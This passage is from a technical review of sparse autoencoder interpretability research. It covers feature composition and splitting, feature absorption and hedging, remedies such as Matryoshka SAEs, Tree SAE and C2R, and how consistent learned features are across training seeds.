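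The meta-latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's performance fell only slightly. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions of latents in smaller ones.

### Why the loss favours combinations and splits

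The sparsity penalty gives one reason to expect this. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes had a lower penalty than the six-latent one, but it had enough latents for every combination. In practice the number of latents is limited, and a latent used for a combination cannot represent a missing feature. We can calculate whether adding a combination or a missing feature lowers the loss more.

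Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and are each either absent or present at strength 1. The L1 penalty makes a latent fire too weakly by λ/2, so for a component of strength a the penalty and the remaining error add up to

λa − λ²/4

With λ = 0.1, separate latents for A and B add 0.195 to the loss on an input that contains both. A single latent for the pair represents a component of strength √2 and adds 0.139, which is 0.056 less. A latent for a missing feature C removes a squared error of 1 but adds 0.0975, so it reduces the loss by about 0.90 on each input that contains C. A latent for the pair therefore reduces the loss more than a latent for C if A and B occur together more than 16 times as often as C. With λ = 0.3, this threshold drops to about 5 times.

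Concepts in text differ in frequency by far more than that, so a growing dictionary should pick up combinations of common features and new rare features at the same time, which is what Leask and colleagues observed. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs also favour combining a pair of features, since the combination uses one active latent instead of two.

*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* argues that lowering the sparsity penalty might bring back the missing feature but also lose the sparse representation, which would return researchers to polysemantic units. There may be no penalty weight that avoids both problems.

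Composition is not inevitable, however. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that any local minimum of the loss must meet. Sparse features that occur independently meet them. Dictionary learning is stable for features when switching one off does not change the possible values of the others. For two features of which at least one is always present, stability depends on the angle between their directions.

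The loss can also favour splitting features that have no real subdivisions. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on points scattered around two centres in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two latents, at every penalty weight up to about 7, because the extra latents fitted the scatter around the centres. The survey also describes an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the direction along which a layer's activations varied most, although changing that direction had no effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained on the network's output as well devoted two latents to that direction. The number of latents for something can therefore reflect how much it varies more than how much the network uses it.

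### Does this rule out canonical units?

Leask and colleagues combine the two results to argue against canonical units in SAEs. Small dictionaries are incomplete because larger ones contain novel latents, and the latents in large ones are not atomic because they can be decomposed, so no single dictionary size gives a canonical list.

Novel latents in larger dictionaries are strong evidence that the smaller dictionaries tested were incomplete, but a still larger one could contain every feature. Ruling that out would require showing that latents begin to represent combinations of features before the dictionary contains all the individual ones. The calculation above makes this plausible for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. It doesn't show that the network lacks atomic features, because the same penalty would produce combinations even if the network had a definite list of atomic features.

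If a dictionary contains every atomic feature plus some combinations, researchers could also remove the combinations. Meta-SAEs seem to offer a way to do this, but researchers have to choose their size too. Leask and colleagues found that a meta-SAE's latents resemble those of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so a different number of meta-latents would probably give a different set of supposed atomic features.

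A decoder direction may split into parts that the network does not use. Shi and colleagues object that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights without testing activations or interventions. Related features can also share a direction without being built from common parts. Bricken and colleagues suspected that features lie close together mainly because they have similar effects on the output. Suppose a network had an indivisible feature for each of fifty scientists, and all of these features made words about science more likely. Their directions would have a common component, and a meta-SAE would probably find it and label it "scientist". The remaining 45% of the variance could then be what distinguishes each feature, not just fitting error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) draws a more limited conclusion from the meta-SAE result, that the learned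 latents still overlap and share structure.

Representing a combination directly can even be useful to a network. In a one-layer model, the effects of separate features on next-token scores approximately add up. If the model represented "the" and "physics" separately, it could raise the scores of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics, but could not further boost nouns that are likely only when both are present. Bricken and colleagues note that a dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. They thought the L1 penalty might be exaggerating the number of such latents, but that some were probably real.

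Researchers could help decide a case like Einstein by changing only the "German" part of the direction and checking whether later layers respond as they do to that part in other latents. If the layers respond only to the whole direction, there is good reason to count "Einstein" as a single vehicle, even if its decoder direction decomposes neatly. The published meta-SAE experiments do not include this test, so they are much better evidence about the dictionary's geometry than about the network's own parts.

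Whether a dictionary is complete also depends on what it is supposed to contain. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask whether some group of ReLU latents can be active together on exactly that set. The inputs that activate the whole group always form a convex region, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its points. If an input outside the concept lies between inputs inside it, no finite group can isolate the concept, however large the dictionary. An SAE can therefore lack some human concepts without missing any feature of the network.

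### Does the number of latents level off?

Across the three SAE dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the number of latents that fired in a sample of 10 million tokens rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million to 12 million. If the layer had a fixed list of features, one might expect this number to level off once the dictionary had room for all of them. The share of latents that never fired also rose, from 2% to 35% to 65%. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce that share, so its growth may not mean that a plateau was beginning.

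Reconstruction error keeps falling as well, though more slowly. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, the first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents, by 6%. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues cite a fit by Engels and colleagues in which the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of size m is

0.186 + 2.708·m^(−0.317)

This fit gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 25% for 131,000, and never falls below 18.6%. If it held at every size, dictionaries would keep improving as they grew but never become complete. But the 18.6% limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes measured, and another method might explain some of what is left.

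No one dictionary size is the most useful for every task either. Leask and colleagues used single latents to predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, and found that the best dictionary size depended on the dataset. On a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size. Shi and colleagues describe results from models trained on board games in which dictionaries of 8,192 latents captured the state of the board better than dictionaries of 4,096, although standard measures did not distinguish the two sizes. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

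There are signs of a plateau for other quantities. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count "effective features" by weighting each latent by its share pⱼ of the total activation:

F = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

If 100 latents are equally active, F is 100, and latents that hardly ever fire add almost nothing to it. In a toy network, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. F also correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition in toy models.

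But F can still rise when latents split. If every latent splits into two equally active halves, F doubles. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, F is 6 for one perfect dictionary and 9 for the other. A plateau in F therefore shows that a particular training procedure has stopped dividing the activation among more latents. Because this depends on the penalty, the analyst still has some influence over where it stops.

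The clearest plateau comes from a method that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into a sum of simple pieces. For each input, the method marks a few pieces as necessary. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

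This requirement directly penalises splitting. Suppose one piece split into ten narrow versions, only one of which was marked as necessary on each input. Some tests would leave several of the other nine switched on, and because these respond to similar activations, the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction. There is no comparable test for an SAE, because its inactive latents contribute nothing to the output.

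Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, but the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity stayed about the same. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. As the transcoder dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost proportionally. The researchers attribute this growth to splitting, based on the geometry of the latents.

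This is good evidence that runaway splitting comes from the training objective and is not an unavoidable property of networks. It does not supply the missing count of features, because a piece of a weight matrix is part of a computation, not a state that the computation produces. The pieces also varied between runs. Each consists of two vectors, and when Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from another random seed, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for each vector, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.61 and 0.81 for the two types tested. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that a network has a space of equally good decompositions and no single correct one.

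## Feature absorption and the mixing of correlated features

In feature absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that have its feature, whereas in complete splitting narrower latents replace it. Suppose a latent fires on almost every word that starts with L but not on "lion", because a separate latent for "lion" also supplies the information about its first letter. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate the general latent most strongly would label it "starts with L" and would probably miss the exception.

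### Why training rewards absorption

In a simple example, two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. The parent p stands for "starts with L". The child c stands for "lion" and occurs only with the parent. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the remaining 70%. Each feature has strength 1 when present.

A faithful dictionary has one latent with direction p and another with direction c. An absorbing dictionary keeps p for its first latent but gives the second the direction (p + c)/√2. The first latent's encoder subtracts the child's reading from the parent's, so the latent fires at 1 when the parent is alone and at 0 when both are present. The second latent then fires at √2 and rebuilds p + c by itself. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but their average L1 costs differ:

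faithful: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40

absorbing: 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.34

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version of this comparison and shows that TopK SAEs have the same bias, because absorption, like composition, uses one fewer active latent.

Training can also reach the absorbing dictionary gradually. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider a child latent with direction c + δp and a parent latent that fires at 1 − δ when both features are present. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ between 0 and 1. With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the cost is

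0.2 + 0.1·(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls steadily from 0.40 to 0.34 as δ rises. An SAE that starts out faithful therefore lowers its loss with each small step towards absorption.

Both dictionaries have two latents, so absorption changes which states are on the list but not the number of states. One list has "starts with L" and "lion", and the other has "starts with L but isn't lion" and "lion, including its first letter". The number changes only if specific latents absorb all of the general latent's cases. In that case, called a complete split, the general latent never fires and the list is one entry shorter.

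A researcher using the usual matching rules would miss the difference between these two dictionaries. The parent latents have a decoder similarity of 1 and a firing similarity of 0.82, and the child latents have 0.71 and 1, respectively. All four values are above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the researcher would count the dictionaries as containing the same two features.

### Absorption in a spelling task

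Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word after a few solved examples. Spelling suits this purpose because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and used it as the ground truth. For each probe, they then picked the Gemma Scope latent with the closest encoder direction.

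No SAE classified words by first letter as well as the probes did. Latents in very sparse SAEs were usually correct when they fired but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs detected more words but also produced more false positives.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, a latent for "starts with S" fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent usually does, so it added about as much along the probe's direction.

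Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on this contribution. They removed the latents one at a time and compared the correct letter's score with the average score of the other letters. For the word "short", removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they kept the part of that latent along the probe direction and removed only the rest, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the letter from the probe-direction part, which the "short" latent had absorbed.

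To measure absorption across many SAEs, they first set aside ordinary splits, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L. They added latents to a letter's group as long as each one clearly improved classification. They looked for words that the whole group missed but the probe classified correctly. A word counted as absorbed if removing some other latent had a clearly larger effect than removing any of the rest, and that latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

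Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report a very high rate, 0.49, for a standard type of SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 40 were active on average.

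These rates are probably underestimates. The rule misses cases where several latents absorb the first letter together, or where the main latent fires weakly instead of not at all. Chanin and colleagues also chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, so the trends are more informative than the exact figures. The method stops working after layer 17 because by then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word has little effect.

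### Are the probes the right standard?

A silent latent counts as an error here only because a probe finds the letter in the activation. A successful probe shows only that the property can be read from the activation, a claim that Shi and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale of claims about features, well below the claim that the network uses the property. Zhang and colleagues treat human concepts and a model's units as two families of sets that need not coincide. Perhaps Gemma has one state for "short" that carries both its spelling and its meaning, and another for S-words that have no state of their own. The absorbing dictionary would then be the correct description, and the latent's silence on "short" would reflect how the model represents the word.

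The test on "short" is evidence against this. If the model spelled "short" using a rule specific to that word, the rest of the latent should have affected the answer, but it did not. The later layers seem to have used a direction common to S-words. This evidence is detailed but covers only one word, and the method for measuring absorption across many words omits the test's second step. The test also used spelling prompts, and the later layers may well process "short" as a unit in ordinary text.

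Absorption increases with dictionary size and sparsity while the model stays the same, so most of the gaps must come from the SAE. This is a stronger reason to doubt the absorbing dictionaries, and it makes any particular gap poor evidence about the model. It does not prove that a latent without gaps matches one of the model's own states.

### Narrow dictionaries mix features

A smaller dictionary has less absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features. They call this hedging because a latent that can't properly represent two features represents a bit of both.

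In the earlier example, suppose the SAE has only one latent, and ignore the sparsity penalty and the constant vector. If the latent's direction is p, it reconstructs the parent exactly but misses the child on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. Turning the direction 22.5 degrees towards c makes the reconstruction of the parent slightly worse but recovers part of the child. This lowers the average error to 0.059, the minimum for any single direction, so the best single latent matches neither feature.

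Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty, which causes absorption. Raising the penalty does not remove hedging between a parent and its child, because the child never occurs alone, so mixing it into the parent's latent doesn't make that latent fire more often. Hedging also doesn't require a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. In toy experiments, a strong enough penalty prevented mixing between weakly correlated features, but not between features that tended not to occur together.

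To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over the features that the old ones had mixed in. The old directions shifted more along the new ones than along random directions at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. For example, a new latent for style sheets drew most heavily on an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use when linking to style sheets and other files.

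A larger dictionary can therefore change old entries slightly, as well as split them or add new ones. A latent that "reappears" in the larger dictionary may have a different direction and a cleaner meaning. If the network has a correct list of features, a small dictionary usually matches part of it only approximately. Because absorption worsens with dictionary size while hedging lessens, changing the size alone is unlikely to remove both.

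### The wrong number of active latents

Sparsity can cause the same mixing even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the average number of active latents has a correct value and that most SAEs in use fall below it. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice that balances a simpler description against a better reconstruction.

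In one experiment, synthetic activations were built from 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents learned all 50 correctly. With an average of 18, the SAE still learned many of them, but with an average of 5, every latent was a mixture. Training produced mixtures because they lowered the reconstruction error. When only 5 latents could be active, the mixed dictionary that training found had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary.

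In a smaller test with five features, two of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Even this small shortfall caused training to move the SAE away from the correct dictionary. They also prove that when an SAE allows too few active latents, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity can therefore rank the correct dictionary below a wrong one.

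In a real network, nobody knows the correct number of active latents. One proposed proxy is the similarity between decoder directions, which increases when latents mix features because mixed latents share components. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents was lowest at the true value of 11. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. SAEs near that point were also the best at classifying text with a few latents. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents.

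If this is right, roughly 200 features are active at once in a typical activation. This is not a count of all the features in the network. But the evidence for 200 is much weaker than the evidence that very low values are bad. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range, and in another its minimum was at about 200 for one type of SAE and 250 to 300 for another. With 750 active latents, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single setting that suits every latent.

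### Three remedies for absorption

Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Gaps in the early, general latents therefore increase the reconstruction error of the smaller dictionaries, which don't have the later latents to fill them.

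*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the architecture. It assigns latents to parents and lets a child fire only if its parent fires. If "lion" is a child of "starts with L", the absorbing dictionary is impossible, because it requires "lion" to fire when "starts with L" does not. During training, the method reassigns inactive children to other parents.

C2R, the method of Jin and colleagues, penalises latents whose decoder directions are similar, without using an explicit hierarchy. For each latent, it finds the nearest neighbour, adds up the overall strengths of the two across a batch of inputs, and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between their decoder directions, so perpendicular latents incur no penalty.

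In the two-latent example, these changes reverse the ranking of the dictionaries. The nested error is calculated assuming that the parent latent alone forms the inner dictionary, and the C2R figure is scaled so that it doesn't depend on batch size.

| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 cost | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Active latents per input, on average | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Squared error of the parent latent alone (Matryoshka) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
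| C2R penalty | 0 | 0.45 |

Matryoshka SAEs have the largest measured effect. At an average of 40 active latents, they cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents per first letter from three to one. But the share of variance they explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

They also bring back hedging, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. In the example, an inner dictionary with one latent has an error of 0.10 when the latent's direction is p, but training can reduce this to 0.059 by tilting the latent towards the child. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel. Weighting each level at about three quarters of the next larger one improved several scores on Gemma and kept absorption low. But no single weight suits every group of features, so some hedging and absorption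 remained.

On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, Tree SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE and reconstructed the activations better. Its main drawback was that many of its latents never fired. On Gemma 2 2B, C2R reduced absorption compared with standard SAEs and with an earlier method that also discourages similar directions, without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs still had less absorption in that comparison, but they were the only type that lowered the model's performance when their reconstructions replaced its activations.

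Matryoshka SAEs look like the best choice if removing absorption is the only goal, while C2R seems better where accurate reconstruction matters more. However, all of these absorption scores come from the first-letter task, and spelling has an unusually clear hierarchy, so a method that does well on letters could do less well on concepts whose boundaries are disputed.

### The right list, or a preference for hierarchy?

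In the two-feature example, the activations are p on 20% of inputs and p + c on 10%, whichever dictionary describes the network correctly. An L1 penalty selects the absorbing dictionary, and a nested loss or C2R favours the faithful one. Neither result depends on how the network uses the activations. If the network had one state for "lion" and another for all other L-words, a nested loss or C2R would still push the SAE towards a general "starts with L" latent.

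Bussmann and colleagues generated artificial activations from a tree of features. Their Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree almost perfectly, while an ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features. This shows that the method can find a hierarchy when one exists, but they would also need to test it on data without a hierarchy to show that it doesn't impose one.

*Tree SAE* gives examples of false hierarchies. One latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", and it passed the usual test for being a child of the first because the time latent was always weakly active on those words. The paper therefore adds a second test, which requires the directions of both latents to align with a probe for the child's concept. Tree SAE produced more pairs that passed both tests than the other methods, but some pairs in its own tree still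 failed. Its architecture ensures that a child fires only when its parent does, but the two may still be unrelated in meaning.

C2R has a different bias because it treats latents with similar directions as probably redundant. Related features may well have similar directions in a network, as Bricken and colleagues suspected, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress such features even when they are distinct.

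More varied activations can provide some independent evidence about whether to list a parent feature separately from its child. In one toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary while the child's stayed fixed. The child latent absorbed most of the parent but could not track its changing strength, so the parent latent kept firing weakly as a correction. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 if the parent's strength was 1 and at 0.12 if it was 0.9. This correction shows that the parent varies separately, which is a reason to list it separately. If "lion" always came with exactly the same amount of "starts with L" in a network, this evidence would be missing, and only experiments on the later layers could settle whether to list the two separately.

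Performance on practical tasks also gives the remedies some support. Matryoshka SAEs were much better than standard ones at removing one concept from the activations without disturbing others. This suggests that their latents correspond better to human concepts and, somewhat less directly, that they correspond to the network's own states. But a method that had found the network's own list of states should find it again in a second training run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the nested loss does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

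## How features change with the random seed

The random seed used to train an SAE has nothing to do with the network under study, so if two training runs differ only in their seeds and learn different latents, the difference must come from the SAE. Changing the dictionary size or sparsity might only change the level of detail, so changing the seed is a cleaner test of whether SAEs find a list of features that belongs to the network.

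### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained nine TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) of Pythia-160M. All nine saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The first two runs shared only 42% of their latents, when a match required both the encoder and the decoder directions to agree. For SAEs trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, the figure was 30%.

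The share of a dictionary's latents with no counterpart in other runs fell slowly as more runs were searched, from 58% with one other run to about 35% with eight.

In these experiments, SAEs trained with different seeds agreed less when the dictionary or k was larger, and more when training was longer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that feature absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because longer training and a smaller k worsen absorption but increase agreement.

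Earlier studies reported much higher agreement, such as the 94% that Leask and colleagues found between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Those dictionaries were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed on GPT-2 that SAEs of that kind agree more than TopK SAEs.

Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the Gemma Scope SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that all of these SAEs started from the same seed, and they think the matching likely depended on this. A shared seed can produce similar latents even if nothing in the activations favours them, so Gemma Scope can't show whether SAEs trained from different seeds would learn similar latents.

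Studies also disagree on whether L1 or TopK features are more consistent across seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found TopK more consistent than L1. They match latents one-to-one by decoder direction and average the absolute cosines over the whole dictionary, without a threshold, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues report the share of latents that recur in at least 95% of runs.

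| SAE type | Recur in at least 95% of runs, GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Average cosine, Pythia-160M (Song and colleagues) | Average cosine, Gemma 2 2B (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 52% | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The GPT-2 column compares SAEs with about 60 active latents each. For the other two columns, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each type and kept the one with the highest agreement.

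Latents that almost never fire may account for much of the reversal. In Song and colleagues' L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries for Pythia, many latents fired very rarely or not at all, and their low similarity across runs pulled the averages down. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss that revives inactive latents. The score therefore depends on how an analyst treats such latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1.

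The L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 also paid for their stability. They explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

### Which latents reappear

Latents differ widely in how often they recur across runs, which an average of this kind does not show. Gerasimov and colleagues did 96 runs on GPT-2, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that figure. Half of the latents recurred in almost every run, and a tenth recurred in almost none. They call the first group stable and the second unstable.

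Removing stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction damaged it far more than removing unstable ones, and did far more damage to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the result was put back into the model. This was true even though four unstable latents were removed for every stable one, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones).

Typical unstable latents fire on words that begin with "Tor" or contain "cran", while typical stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or on "so as to" and similar phrases. Automatic descriptions contain the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

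A latent can have an accurate description and still not recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested whether the description predicted where the latent fires. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was right 87% of the time. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words.

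Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those latents could still score highly, but the stable group collapsed. This is good evidence that recurring latents reflect something GPT-2 learned in training, since TopK SAEs do not produce a large stable group from arbitrary activations.

Researchers can partly predict from a single run which latents will reappear under other seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M. They compared latents that had a match in both other runs with latents that had a match in neither. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In pairs with one latent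 from each group, crowding identified the stable latent 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, 61% for firing frequency and 87% for six measurements combined.

Latents with close neighbours recurred more often across runs than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because it seemed that an isolated direction would have to appear in every run, while the directions learned in a crowded region could vary.

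A latent in a crowded region could have a match only because many directions lie nearby. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing firing patterns. Stable latents and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations close to zero. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there were not just a result of crowding.

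All of these studies feed the activations to every run in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs could be lower than the published figures.

### Is the training at fault?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE loss, which has many local optima. In the conference version of their paper, they add that TopK worsens the disagreement because its output jumps when one latent displaces another among the k largest. Local optima explain how two runs can reach different solutions, but not whether one solution is correct and the others are failures of training.

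Longer training reduces the differences between runs, but only up to a point, which suggests that undertraining explains only some of them. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 64, the stable share of the latents they could classify rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

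A better training method might succeed where more data does not. An ordinary encoder computes all the firing strengths in a single pass, and these are often not the best strengths for its dictionary. On synthetic data, *Beyond SAEs* kept the dictionary of a trained ReLU SAE fixed and recalculated the strengths separately for each input, which raised their correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. The paper's ConSDL method does this calculation throughout training, which improves the dictionary too. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including several in which ordinary SAEs failed.

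On real models the improvement was smaller. Across two vision and two language models, decoder directions from different ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This was 18% higher than the average for six types of SAE but only 2% higher than the best of them. Poor optimization therefore causes some of the disagreement between runs, probably a large part in SAEs with little training, but better optimization has not removed all of it. The remaining disagreement does not prove that the activations allow several decompositions, because ConSDL may have its own shortcomings on real activations.

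### Is there a free choice of directions?

Two runs could find the same region of activation space but divide it differently. If sparsity does not favour one set of directions within the region, each run may learn a different set.

Gerasimov and colleagues generated synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, of which 80 had unrestricted directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The latents still reconstructed the shared plane. Two directions are enough to span it, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct it.

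The individual features could still be approximately recovered from the data. Suppose an activation contains only one of the 20 features and the SAE represents it with a slightly wrong latent. Adding the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution gives roughly the right direction. Gerasimov and colleagues collected these corrected vectors, sorted them into 20 clusters and used the cluster centres as new decoder directions, which were much closer to the true features. They had to know in advance that there were 20 features. But the experiment shows that the data can determine features that SAE training leaves undetermined, so unstable latents do not show that a network lacks definite features.

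In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupy a similar region in every run. A simple classifier trained to recognise their decoder directions in one run did almost as well on another. The main directions along which these latents varied in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs.

The region is large, however. The effective rank of the unstable latents, an estimate of how many dimensions their directions use, was 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. The claim that directions can be chosen freely within hundreds of dimensions is also much weaker than the claim that they can be chosen freely within a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have found a possible mechanism, which need not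 explain every unstable latent.

The crowding result counts against the simplest version of this account. The 20 features crowded into the synthetic plane are unstable, whereas in Pythia the crowded latents are the stable ones. Lim and colleagues also use the latents' firing patterns to argue that a match is the same feature and not an arbitrary direction from a shared subspace. However, this argument does not cover latents without matches, which Gerasimov and colleagues set out to explain. An SAE could also have a free choice of directions where a concept fills a curve or a surface, because no set of directions is the natural one.

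### Are the missing features just rare?

If a network has more features than the SAE has latents, each training run has to leave out some features, and different runs may leave out different ones. Two dictionaries could then differ even if every latent in both were correct.

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with only 80 latents on synthetic data containing 800 features. The average similarity was 0.75 between latents and true features, and 0.60 between latents from different runs. More common groups of features received a disproportionate share of the latents, with a group that occurred twice as often receiving about two and a half times as many. Rare features should therefore be the ones that change from run to run.

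Real dictionaries show the same pattern. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most common. The interpretable latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run also fit this pattern, since a dictionary with limited space might leave out a latent as specific as one for country names in court citations.

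Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone was a weak predictor. Paulo and Belrose also found a significant number of unmatched latents that fired more often than latents with matches in every run.

The results on dictionary size also don't settle whether dictionaries trained from different seeds disagree because they leave out different features. Quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Either result is compatible with this explanation, because a larger dictionary might leave out fewer features but also reaches further into the rare ones, where it has to make new omissions.

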